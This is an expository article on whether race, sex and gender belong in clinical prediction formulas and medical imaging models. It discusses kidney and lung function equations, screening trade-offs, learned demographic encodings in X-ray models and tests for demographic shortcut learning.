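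A formula rarely needs a patient's sex or gender as such. Kidney formulas include sex largely because men have more muscle on average, while cervical screening depends on whether a patient has a cervix. A transgender man who has taken testosterone for years may have about as much muscle as other men and still have a cervix, so neither "M" nor "F" would be right for both purposes. Gender may be more useful than sex when an outcome depends on behavior or on how others treat the patient, such as whether a doctor takes someone's chest pain seriously.

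### When a category adds information

Let Y be the outcome, X the model's other inputs and A the category. The category adds information when

P(Y | X, A) ≠ P(Y | X),

which means that among people with identical values of X, the chance of the outcome still depends on the category. A difference in prevalence is not enough. In the earlier example of smoking and lung disease, sex adds nothing once the model has an accurate smoking history.

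A difference in prevalence is not necessary either. Suppose that two groups each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a family history of a particular cancer. The cancer develops in 10% of people with a family history and 2% of those without, so each group has 36 cases. Doctors record every family history in group A but miss half of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Family history recorded | 20 cases in 200 people (10%) | 10 cases in 100 people (10%) |
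| No family history recorded | 16 cases in 800 people (2%) | 26 cases in 900 people (2.9%) |

A blank family history is less reassuring in group B, because some of the blanks are mistakes. A model without the group label would assign everyone with a blank history a risk of 2.5%, which is too high for group A and too low for group B. If doctors offered screening above a risk of 2.7%, they would offer it to none of these people using this model, but to all 900 in group B using a model that included the label. The label would no longer improve predictions if doctors recorded group B's family histories properly.

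*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) found a similar pattern among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know, although they were slightly more likely to develop the disease. A reported family history was associated with 80% higher odds of cancer among White participants, but only 2% higher odds among Black participants.

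Zink and colleagues then compared a race-blind model with one that included race and let the effect of family history differ by race. The race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. Adding race raised the AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.613, but it changed who would be prioritized for screening. Black participants, who were 69% of the sample, made up 66% of the higher-risk half under the race-blind model and 74% under the model that included race.

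Poor records are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If family history mattered equally in both groups, missed histories alone could reduce an 80% increase to 2% only if nearly everyone whose family history was left blank actually had one. False reports, chance or other differences between the groups must also play a part. Adding education, income and insurance to the model did not change the result, so these usual social measures did not capture whatever race stood for here.

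### Better predictions and better decisions

A category can make predictions considerably more accurate without changing many decisions. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used survey data on about 18,000 US adults to predict diabetes from age and body-mass index. Without race, the model was badly calibrated. About 2% of Asian patients whose predicted risk was 1% had diabetes, compared with just under 1.5% of White patients whose predicted risk was 2%. Most of this miscalibration persisted when the researchers added waist size, family history, income, insurance and several other factors.

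Yet 84% of Asian patients and at least 93% of every other group got the same screening recommendation whether or not the model used race. For patients whose recommendation changed, the change made little difference, because their risk was close to 1.5%, the point where the benefit of screening roughly equals its cost. The researchers value a detected case at 70 times the cost of a screening test. If a test costs $100, not screening someone with a 2% risk loses $140 in expected benefit and saves $100, a net loss of $40. The average gain from using race was about $1.50 per person overall and nearly $8 per Asian person.

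In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, the same team, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), found that at least 95% of decisions for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer stayed the same without race. They assumed that the existing formulas with race were correct and averaged over race to create the versions without it. Their results therefore show how much difference including race would make if it improved the estimates, but not whether it does.

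Using race in a model helps more when treatment is scarce. A hospital that can treat only a quarter of its patients has to turn away people who would benefit substantially, so ranking patients wrongly does more harm. In the heart disease example, when statins were restricted to the riskiest 25%, using race gained Black patients about 80 units of benefit per 10,000 people, on top of the 533 that the race-blind model provided. A unit is the benefit of treating one person who would otherwise develop the disease. Without rationing, no group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 for any of the three diseases.

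Adding race can also help some groups at the expense of others. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in southern California who had surgery to remove a colorectal tumour. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of White patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other groups. The researchers flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 5% for closer follow-up. Each arrow in the table goes from the model without race to the model with it. Net benefit is the number of recurrences caught minus a penalty for false alarms, shown as a percentage of the best possible score.

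| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed | 3.1% → 7.9% | 8.3% → 7.0% | 12.0% → 9.2% | 10.0% → 1.6% |
| False positive rate | 69.1% → 64.1% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 64.4% → 81.9% |
| Net benefit | 62.7% → 60.4% | 72.5% → 70.9% | 65.2% → 66.2% | 65.7% → 67.5% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model more accurate for minority patients and fairer on several measures. Calibration for Black patients improved markedly, but the model with race missed more recurrences among White patients, and the largest gap between groups in false positive rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Net benefit for Black patients was slightly lower with race in the model than without it. The reduction in missed recurrences among Black patients also amounts to roughly one patient, since only about 76 Black patients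 in the study had a recurrence.

The team also fitted a separate model for each group. This lowered the AUROC for Hispanic and Asian patients from 0.72 to 0.68, probably because each group had too few patients to learn from. A category can therefore contain information even when there is too little data for a model to use it.

### Kidney function

The best-known dispute over race in a medical formula concerns the glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly means injecting a substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, so doctors usually estimate it from blood levels of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A high level may mean that the kidneys are failing to remove creatinine or that the patient has a lot of muscle.

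A widely used formula from 2009 raised Black patients' estimated kidney filtration rate by about 16%, which made their kidneys look healthier. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains that Black Americans had higher creatinine on average, and researchers conjectured that they had more muscle. In the United States, patients can start accruing waiting time for a transplant once their filtration rate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got an estimate of 21 and did not qualify. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the formula delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

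In 2021 the group behind the formula published a version without race. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* describes twelve health systems around Philadelphia where 721 patients joined the kidney transplant list or moved up it after the hospitals switched to the new version. The number of donated kidneys did not change, so other patients presumably had to wait longer.

The new formula's errors still differ by race. According to *Impact of race-based and race-free CKD-EPI equations on estimated glomerular filtration rate*, it slightly underestimates kidney function in African Americans and slightly overestimates it in others. An underestimate can lead to an earlier referral, but also to unnecessary treatment or too low a dose of a drug. The errors may be larger elsewhere. *Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease* compared the formula with direct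 measurements in British patients and found that it underestimated filtration by 7.6 units in Black patients and overestimated it by 7.5 in South Asian patients. The old formula did not adjust for South Asian patients either, since it distinguished only between Black patients and everyone else.

In Amsterdam, by contrast, the choice of formula made little practical difference. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that, among 21,617 adults, the new formula lowered estimates of kidney function for people of Ghanaian and African Surinamese descent but left almost everyone's diagnosis the same. The study did not follow either group's kidney function over time.

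A better option may be to replace the muscle-dependent marker with cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter but whose level in the blood depends much less on muscle. Lamb and colleagues tested both markers against direct measurement in 1,167 English patients with moderate kidney disease. Using creatinine alone, the 2009 formula came within 30% of the measured value for 90.2% of patients, and the 2021 formula for 88.0%. Formulas using both markers did so for 94.9% of patients, whether or not they included race. A formula that uses cystatin C and age, but neither race nor sex, did so for 91.0%.

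In this study, a second blood test improved accuracy more than race did. But only 60 of the patients were Black, so the study provides little evidence about how well the formulas work for Black patients, whom the dispute most concerns. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* provides some support, reporting that the race-free formulas with both markers also narrowed the differences between Black and other patients.

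Direct measurements also have errors. One manufacturer's cystatin C test gave readings that were too high, so the cystatin C formula's estimate was within 30% of measured kidney function for only 72.5% of patients. After the researchers corrected for this, the figure rose to 89.5%. The test also costs about £3.80, compared with £0.43 for creatinine. US guidelines support using cystatin C to confirm a creatinine result, but England's guidance does not yet recommend it.

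### Lung function

Lung tests use race differently. A patient blows into a spirometer, and a doctor compares the volume with the norm for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Equations from 2012 also adjusted the norm for race. If the norm is 3.4 litres for a Black patient and 4.0 for an otherwise similar White patient, a combined norm might be 3.7. A Black patient who blows 2.9 litres then reaches 85% of the Black norm but 78% of the combined one. With a cutoff of 80%, the patient would be classed as impaired only under the combined norm.

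The dispute is about why the norms differ. If the difference is harmless, ignoring it labels healthy people as ill. If it reflects pollution, poverty or undiagnosed disease among the supposedly healthy people in the reference data, adjusting for race hides the damage. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* notes that genetic ancestry and environment both affect lung function, and that race cannot stand in for either. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended that doctors replace race-specific norms with "race-neutral" equations, which are a weighted average of the old race-specific ones.

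In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, switching to race-neutral equations gave 22.8% of Black patients a more severe rating and 19.3% of White patients a milder one. Almost nobody moved in the opposite direction. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* examined how such patients fared later. Black patients whom only the new equations classified as abnormal followed a similar course to those whom both sets classified as abnormal, and White patients who became normal under the new equations resembled those who were normal under both. This suggests that the new ratings are more accurate, although the data come from a single center.

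Overall, the two sets of equations predict symptoms, hospital admissions and death about equally well. Within one racial group, they rank people in nearly the same order and differ mainly in where the cutoff falls, but jobs and benefits depend on that cutoff. The race-neutral equations would nearly double the number of Black workers nationwide whose lung function disqualifies them from firefighting. They would also raise disability payments to Black veterans by about $1.1 billion a year and reduce those to White veterans by about $0.5 billion. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned these estimates.

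Even the medical effects are mixed. A worse rating can lead to earlier treatment, but it also makes surgeons less likely to recommend removing a lung tumour. That may protect some Black patients from complications but deny others a cure.

### Keeping race or replacing it

By late 2026, much of US medicine had moved away from race-based formulas, as KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes. New guidelines for predicting heart disease have also dropped race. But the change is incomplete. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 kidney formula unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging the use of race-free estimates in medication decisions.

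In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Manski argues that a doctor who wants to do the best for a patient should use any readily available information that improves the prediction, including race, even without knowing why it helps. Some patients may find the use of race offensive, but they might accept it if the health benefit is large enough. Zink and colleagues' results strengthen this case, because dropping race from their model would have given Black patients lower priority for screening.

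One weakness of the argument is that race may only help a model reproduce doctors' mistakes, as with mislabeled X-rays. Coots and colleagues add that using race may encourage the belief that racial differences are biological and make some patients trust medicine less. They think these harms could outweigh the benefit where race changes few decisions, as in their screening examples.

The case for replacing race is that it predicts disease only as a crude proxy for something else. Manski accepts that knowing a patient's DNA and environment might make race irrelevant. For kidney function, studies of cystatin C come close to showing that measuring it does this. For diabetes and colorectal cancer, though, race still improved predictions after researchers added the factors it seemed most likely to stand in for. Until someone finds the missing factors, removing race makes those models less accurate,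 which matters most when screening or treatment is scarce.

Removing race from a formula may also fail to remove it from models trained on the formula's earlier results. CHCF (2026), a health foundation in California, urges hospitals to list the race-based tools they still use and warns that AI could spread the old biases and make them harder to detect. For instance, a model trained to predict past diagnoses of lung disease would learn from labels doctors assigned using race-specific norms. If it could recover race from an X-ray, it could reproduce the adjustment without being given the patient's race.

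## The case for learned, task-specific encodings

A model that picks up signs of race or sex from an X-ray need not reproduce the categories on a hospital form. Petersen and colleagues compare two kinds of model. One relies on a recorded group label, either in training, to make representations match across groups, or in use, to choose the threshold or risk adjustment for each patient. The other never receives a label and learns from the images whatever information about sex or ancestry improves its predictions. They argue that the model without the label may be preferable, for three reasons:

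1. Categories such as race and gender are coarse, and people drew them mainly for social and cultural purposes, not to predict disease.
2. A model trained on a medical task can learn just those aspects of sex or ancestry that matter for the task.
3. It can represent these aspects as matters of degree, which may help patients who fall between the usual categories, such as nonbinary patients and those of mixed race.

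If all three hold, encoding group membership could help a model by sparing it the biases built into human-defined categories. Petersen and colleagues present this as an idealized possibility, not a finding, and say it is an important question whether real models learn such an encoding.

Few researchers would dispute that the categories are coarse, since the census has often changed its list of races and people apply them inconsistently to photographs. Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, add that people with the same label can have a trait to very different degrees, and that many labeling schemes allow only one group per person, which erases people of mixed ancestry from the data. This matters when a hospital bases decisions on the labels. Suppose it calls back patients in group A if their risk is above 10%, and patients in group B if it is above 15%. It would then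 call back a patient with a 12% risk and one parent from each group only if someone had recorded them as group A.

### Faithful to what?

A learned encoding may represent people more faithfully than a category does, depending on whether the encoding should reflect the outcome, its causes, or the way society treats people.

An encoding is faithful to the outcome if it keeps everything in the image that helps to predict it. With X for the image, Z for the representation and Y for the outcome, this means

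P(Y | Z) = P(Y | X).

An exact copy of the image would meet this condition, but a task-specific encoding should also leave out information the task doesn't need. For a single yes-or-no outcome, the smallest representation that meets the condition is one number, the patient's risk. A 30-year-old woman and a 70-year-old man who both have a 12% risk would then have identical representations. An ideal task-specific encoding would therefore reflect sex and ancestry only to the extent that they raise or lower the risk, rather than describe them in finer detail. A model that detects 14 conditions would need only 14 such numbers, whereas Glocker and colleagues' disease model has 1,024.

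Faithfulness to causes is more demanding, because the encoding would have to represent whatever produces the disease, such as smoking or a hormone, and not just something that accompanies it. Training a model to predict disease does not separate causes from correlates. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that leaves a recognizable mark on the image. A model could predict severe illness quite well from the mark, even though the machine does not cause the illness. Race categories are also poor guides to causes, but a learned encoding is not necessarily better.

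A coarse category such as race may be the most accurate description available for studying how society treats people. People who discriminate, in police stops for example, act on the race they perceive, whatever the other person's ancestry or physiology. A finely graded encoding of chest anatomy would not help detect such discrimination. Petersen and colleagues' argument is about prediction, so even if it succeeds, it gives no reason to replace race in a study of discrimination.

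### Does training keep only what the task needs?

Ordinary training does not ensure that a model learns only the relevant aspects of sex or ancestry, because the final layer can ignore the rest. Only experiments can show how much irrelevant information remains.

Glocker and colleagues compared their disease model with a network they trained to predict disease, sex and race together, and Petersen and colleagues find the results encouraging. Sex and race were harder to recover from the disease model, with AUROCs lower by about 0.07 for sex and 0.17 for race. Yet the network trained on all three tasks was no better at detecting disease. For example, its AUROC for identifying X-rays without any abnormality was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the disease model. The disease model evidently had little to gain from encoding sex or race more strongly.

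Glocker and colleagues also examined which differences between patients dominated each representation. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the disease model, the main direction separated patients by disease. Younger patients clustered with those who had no abnormality, and the plots showed no obvious pattern by race or sex. In the network trained on all three tasks, the main direction separated women from men, and the second separated patients by disease. This is roughly what one would expect if training on disease kept information about age because age helps to predict disease, but did little to develop information about sex or race. However, statistical tests found that Black patients differed from White and Asian patients along the disease model's second direction.

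The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Training a network to predict race makes race easy for a single final layer to extract from its representation. Almost any other network will do worse on such a test, even if it contains the same information in a less convenient form. The comparison with the network trained only on everyday photographs is more revealing, because race was about as easy to recover from that network as from the disease model. If disease training had filtered out the irrelevant aspects of race, the disease model should probably have scored lower. The results suggest that disease training added little information about race, but not that it removed any.

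Another approach is to look only at patients with the same diagnosis. If a model encodes sex only because a disease is more common in men, the signal should vanish among patients who all have the disease. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a toolkit that applies 13 detection methods to a model's representations. They grouped X-rays from CheXpert and MIMIC by diagnosis and ran the methods on three networks. On average, 6.6 of the 13 methods detected sex in the CheXpert groups and 6.3 detected race. In the MIMIC groups, 7.0 detected sex, but too few patients were not White to test for race.

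These figures overstate the signal, because three of the methods also detected a signal in artificial data with no demographic information. Without those three, the averages were 3.6, 3.3 and 4.0 out of the remaining 10. Cajas and colleagues describe this as moderate agreement and conclude that disease may explain some but not all of the signal. The signal also varied by hospital. Among patients whose X-rays showed no abnormality, only one of the 13 methods detected sex in CheXpert, compared with five in MIMIC.

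The three networks were general-purpose, so this does not refute the claim that training on a task can isolate what the task needs. Nobody had trained them to detect the diagnosis in question, so their training did not push them to discard information irrelevant to it. Patients with the same diagnosis can also differ in ways that matter for prediction. Suppose that 60% of men with edema have a severe form, but only 30% of women. Severe cases are easier to see, so a good model should be more confident about them. A representation that encoded only severity could then be used to predict sex among these patients with an AUROC of 0.65, even though it contained nothing irrelevant to the task.

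Severity can hardly explain the results for models that did train on a diagnosis. In Parikh and colleagues' X-ray models, probes recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.98 even among patients with the same label. For severity alone to produce that AUROC in the edema example, about 98% of the men and 2% of the women would need to have the severe form. The models could also lose most of their information about sex with little effect on disease detection, so they clearly learned much more about sex than the diagnosis required.

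Parikh and colleagues' paper replaces the 2023 one, and its main text no longer includes the argument that learned encodings could help people who fall between categories. The hope in 2023 was that training might produce a minimal encoding by itself, whereas the newer paper advises developers to reduce encoding to the lowest sufficient level. They could, for instance, penalize a model during training whenever its representation reveals more about group membership than it needs to. But calculating the penalty requires a group label for each training patient, so developers would still depend on human-defined categories and would remove only the excess information that those categories capture.

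### People between categories

A learned encoding might help people whom the categories fit badly, even if it contains more information than it should. Suppose a healthy heart is typically 13 cm wide in men and 11 cm in women, mostly because men tend to have larger bodies. A tall, broad woman might have a healthy heart 12.5 cm wide that looks enlarged by the standard for women. A model that inferred her body size from her ribs could judge her heart correctly. This would benefit anyone whose body is unusual for their category, as well as people who fall between categories.

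However, a model can represent a trait as a matter of degree and still predict poorly for people in the middle. Suppose a trait runs from 0 to 1, everyone in the training data is at 0 or 1, and the risk of disease is 10% at 0 and 30% at 1. A model could fit these data perfectly while giving someone at 0.5 a risk of 10%, 20% or 30%. The true risk might be 12%, even though 20% may seem the natural guess. Only data from people in the middle, or good evidence about how the trait affects the disease, can show what the true risk is.

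The patients whom Petersen and colleagues mention are not necessarily in the middle either. Nonbinary is a gender identity, and a nonbinary patient who has had no hormone treatment or surgery may have the same chest X-ray as anyone else with a similar body. That patient might welcome a model that does not require an M or an F, but its prediction may be no better than one based on the sex recorded at birth. A patient who has taken hormones may have muscles typical of one sex and a skeleton typical of the other, a combination that few training images show. Someone of mixed ancestry may resemble one parent's group in one trait and the other parent's in another. A model would need to represent these traits separately, because a single scale from one group to the other cannot capture such combinations.

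Petersen and colleagues report no experiments on such patients. The nearest evidence comes from work on photographs of faces, in which researchers have tried to replace discrete labels with continuous measures.

Andrews and colleagues set out to describe differences between faces without using race or gender labels. They showed online workers three faces at a time and asked which person looked least like the other two, ignoring such things as expression, lighting and accessories. In all, 1,645 workers made 638,180 judgments about 4,921 faces. The team then trained a network to turn each face into a list of numbers that would predict these judgments. To calculate the similarity of two faces, the model multiplies each number for one face by the corresponding number for the other and adds up the results. If s_ij is the similarity of faces i and j, the predicted chance that a worker picks face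 k as the odd one out is

P(k) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)].

The more alike i and j are, the more likely k is to be the odd one out. If i and j have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 1, the chance of picking k is 58%.

The trained network used 22 dimensions and correctly predicted 61.9% of the judgments set aside for validation, compared with a third for random guessing. No model could have predicted every judgment, because the workers often disagreed. In a separate test with more than 20 judgments for each set of faces, always choosing the majority's answer was right only 65.5% of the time.

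The researchers used no demographic labels in this training, but many of the familiar categories reappeared. Based on people's descriptions of what distinguished the faces along each dimension, the dimensions corresponded to "male", "female", "black", "white", "east asian" and "south asian", as well as to features such as a wide face or baldness. Unlike ordinary labels, the dimensions are continuous, so a face can score moderately on several of them. Faces that people had rated as more typical of a category tended to score higher on the matching dimension. In another test, people who did not know what a dimension meant could still place new faces along it fairly accurately.

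This shows that a model can use continuous values instead of discrete categories, but not that an encoding learned without demographic labels is independent of the categories those labels describe. The encoding may reflect those categories partly because of how the team chose the faces. To get a varied collection, the team had sampled evenly from 56 groups defined by apparent ethnicity, gender and age, which made those differences prominent from the start.

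The encoding also depended on who judged the faces. Another version of the model gave each worker separate weights for how much each dimension counted in their judgments. When the team randomly reassigned judgments to the wrong workers, the model's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 52.8%. A classifier using only the workers' weights could distinguish American workers from Indian ones, and workers of European ancestry from those of Asian ancestry, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.88. The encoding therefore reflects how these particular workers see faces, and a different group might have produced a different encoding. It could still be useful for studying discrimination, which often depends on how someone looks to others.

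In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) started from labels instead. They used a face recognition training set with photographs of 28,000 people, labelled in equal numbers as African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They trained a classifier to predict these labels, and used the probability it gave to each person's own label as a measure of how strongly that person represented the group. They then repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring people from whichever group had the lowest average score, and trained face recognition models on those who remained. For comparison, they trained other models after removing the same number of people at random. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the four groups, in percentage points.

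| People kept | How the others were chosen for removal | Average accuracy | Spread between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | None removed | 94.79% | 1.39 |
| 24,500 | At random | 94.36% | 1.39 |
| 24,500 | Lowest scores | 94.65% | 1.13 |
| 21,000 | At random | 93.85% | 1.44 |
| 21,000 | Lowest scores | 94.01% | 1.11 |
| 14,000 | At random | 91.75% | 1.62 |
| 14,000 | Lowest scores | 91.75% | 0.55 |

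Using the scores narrowed the differences between groups without lowering average accuracy, so they contain useful information that the four labels lack. But with only 14,000 people, much of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on Caucasian faces, which fell from 93.82% to 92.01%. Accuracy on African faces rose from 90.00% to 90.95%. Neto and colleagues also tried two other ways of using the scores. One kept average accuracy at 94.73% with a quarter of the people removed, but it tended to keep people with many photographs, so its models probably had more images to learn from than the randomly reduced ones. The other sometimes gave a wider spread than random removal did.

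These scores measure resemblance to a human-defined category, because the classifier learned from the four labels. The method then discards the people who resemble their category least. Some of them have the wrong label, but others could belong to more than one group, and a continuous encoding was supposed to help those people. The test photographs come from the same four groups, so the results do not show whether the models became better or worse at recognizing people who fall between those groups.

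The results give some reason for concern about this. Accuracy on African test faces was 92.78% when the team kept only the highest-scoring half of the African group, and 89.95% when it kept only the lowest-scoring half. If most of the test faces are typical of the category, training on typical faces would raise the test score while perhaps doing little for people with less typical faces. For Asian faces, accuracy was 93.00% with either half.

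### Knee pain

A medical study from 2021 comes closer to what Petersen and colleagues have in mind. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues asked why Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Radiologists usually grade the damage from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, mainly by looking for bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. If Black patients with the same grade are in more pain, the cause could be something outside the knee, such as stress, or damage inside the knee that the scale does not capture.

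Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient had reported, and used its prediction as an alternative measure of severity. Differences in the radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the additional pain that Black patients reported, while differences in the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The network's only input was the X-ray, so a good part of the pain that the grades don't explain seems to correspond to something visible in the knee.

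The network can give different scores to two Black patients with the same grade, and an equally high score to a white patient with the same overlooked damage. The obvious alternative would have been a race correction, in which a doctor with only the grade and the patient's race adds a fixed amount to every Black patient's severity. This might close the average gap, but it would treat all Black patients with the same grade alike and would not help the white patient. Someone would also have to decide whether a patient of mixed race qualifies for the correction.

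Neural networks can recognize race from X-rays, so this one might instead have predicted more pain for anyone whose knee looked like a Black patient's. A network that detected race perfectly and nothing else could account for the entire racial gap without finding any damage. The share of the gap that a score explains is therefore not enough to show that it measures damage in the knee. The score must also distinguish patients in more pain from those in less pain within each racial group. Pierson and colleagues found similar reductions in the gaps for patients with lower incomes and less education, which makes race detection alone a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because race is correlated with income and education.

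Much of the network's success came from training it to predict the patients' own reports, which let it learn to use features that the scale leaves out. If the researchers had instead trained it on the same X-rays to predict the radiologists' grades, it would have learned to ignore whatever the radiologists ignored. It could have reproduced the grades almost perfectly and still left most of the gap unexplained.

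*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the knee study as part of a recent trend of using algorithms to detect or remedy unfair treatment, instead of only checking the algorithms for bias. It also mentions an algorithm for allocating health resources that may have put Black patients at a disadvantage because it measured need by health costs. If a health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, a model trained on costs will underestimate how much care the Black patients need. Its encoding would be as task-specific as the knee model's and would fit its label just as well, but the label would be a poor measure of what doctors want to know.

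Reported pain is not a perfect label either. The same damage may hurt more in someone who is under stress or sleeps badly, and people differ in how they rate pain. If these influences correlate with anything in the X-ray, the network may learn them along with the damage. A surgeon deciding whether to replace a knee needs to know how much of the pain the operation would relieve, which a prediction of total pain does not show.

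Pierson and colleagues also found that the network's ability to explain the gap depended on the racial and socioeconomic diversity of its training set, presumably because a network can learn to recognize a kind of damage only from knees that have it. They needed each patient's recorded race to discover this and to measure the gap.

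## When demographic encoding is a harmful shortcut

Demographic information that makes a model more accurate at one hospital can make it less accurate at another. A model that relies on such information is using a demographic shortcut. This could happen, for example, if the training hospital has a specialist clinic that draws very sick patients from one neighborhood.

Suppose hospital 1 has 1,000 patients in group A, 30% of whom have a lung disease, and 1,000 in group B, 10% of whom have it. A faint shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups. Among patients with a shadow, 77% of those in group A are sick (240 of 310), compared with 47% of those in group B (80 of 170). A model that recognizes group from the X-ray, and flags anyone with a risk above 50%, will flag every group A patient with a shadow and nobody in group B. At hospital 2, which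 also has 1,000 patients in each group, the disease affects 20% of both, so patients with a shadow in either group have a 67% risk. The model still flags nobody in group B, missing all 200 sick patients in that group. A model that ignores group would flag everyone with a shadow at both hospitals.

| | Errors at hospital 1 | Errors at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that uses group | 230 of 2,000 | 320 of 2,000 |
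| Model that ignores group | 240 of 2,000 | 240 of 2,000 |

Using group prevents 10 errors at hospital 1 and causes 80 at hospital 2. Testing on more patients from hospital 1 would not reveal the problem, because the model that uses group is more accurate there. A probe would not reveal it either, because the same encoding would be useful at both hospitals if hospital 2 had the same prevalences as hospital 1.

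### Encoding and error gaps across trained models

One way to look for shortcuts is to compare many models. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports on 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from MIMIC, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes, six training methods, 12 settings for each method and three random starts. It measures unfairness as the gap between groups in how often a model called sick patients healthy. The gap reached 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

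The team then compared these gaps with how accurately a probe recovered the attribute from each model. A correlation (R) of 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly.

| Task | Attribute | R |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a normal X-ray | Age | 0.82 |
| Recognizing a normal X-ray | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

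These correlations are what one would expect if the models used demographic shortcuts, and the researchers interpret them that way, though they note that a model can encode an attribute without using it. But some training settings may make a model encode more of everything and err more unevenly, for instance by letting it memorize its training data. Encoding and gaps would then rise together even if the encoding didn't affect the predictions. Judging by the p-values, each correlation is also based on a few dozen models rather than thousands, so a few unusual ones could influence it considerably.

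The gaps may not come from shortcuts. In the example, the model misses every sick patient in group B at hospital 1, although its risk estimates there are correct for both groups. If a disease is more common in old age, an accurate model may also miss more cases among the young. The study offers some support for this explanation. Among models for recognizing normal X-rays, those with smaller gaps between age groups tended to have larger calibration differences between those groups (R = −0.85).

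The results from new hospitals are more informative. The researchers tested the MIMIC models on five other X-ray collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Accuracy on MIMIC generally carried over to the other collections, but fairness did not reliably do so. For five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, models with smaller gaps on MIMIC tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. They then compared eight ways of choosing a model using only the MIMIC data. Choosing the model that encoded the least about an attribute led to smaller gaps at the new hospitals, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap on MIMIC. Of the six training methods, adversarial training, which penalizes a model for encoding the attribute, did best.

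Developers could follow this advice even if encoding only predicts the gaps and does not cause them. However, the evidence is mostly about age and sex. Of the five new collections, only Stanford's CheXpert records race, so only eight of the 42 comparisons involved race.

### Shortcut testing

Researchers can test whether encoding affects fairness by deliberately changing the encoding. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this with a network that detects fluid around the lungs. They added a second output that predicted the patient's age. During training, this output could push the network to encode age more strongly or, with the push reversed, less strongly. They trained 125 models, using 25 strengths of push with five random starts each. They then checked whether the models that encoded age more strongly also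 had true and false positive rates that varied more with age.

Their definition of a shortcut differs from the usual one. They call an attribute's effect a shortcut if it changes fairness without making predictions considerably more accurate. This definition lets them test for shortcuts with data from one source and allows that a model's use of age may be partly medically justified.

The researchers checked the method by changing the training data. In the original data, patients with fluid were on average three years older than those without. The researchers left out some patients to make one version with an 11-year difference and another with almost none. They also tested race in a model for enlarged hearts and age in a model for skin conditions. In the table, a positive correlation means that models with stronger encoding were less fair.

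| Task | Attribute | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, larger age difference | Age | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid, balanced ages | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | Race (Black or White) | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Brown and colleagues compared models trained on the two altered datasets that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the odds of being flagged changed by about 47% per decade of age for models trained on the data with the larger age difference, but by only 1.6% for those trained on the balanced data. How strongly a model encoded age was therefore a poor guide to its fairness without knowledge of its training data.

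For enlarged hearts, some of the models that encoded race less were fairer than the original and just as accurate. This is good evidence that the original model's use of race was unnecessary. For fluid, weakening the encoding of age in the original data made the models slightly fairer but also less accurate, so some of the improvement in fairness might be a side effect of making the models worse.

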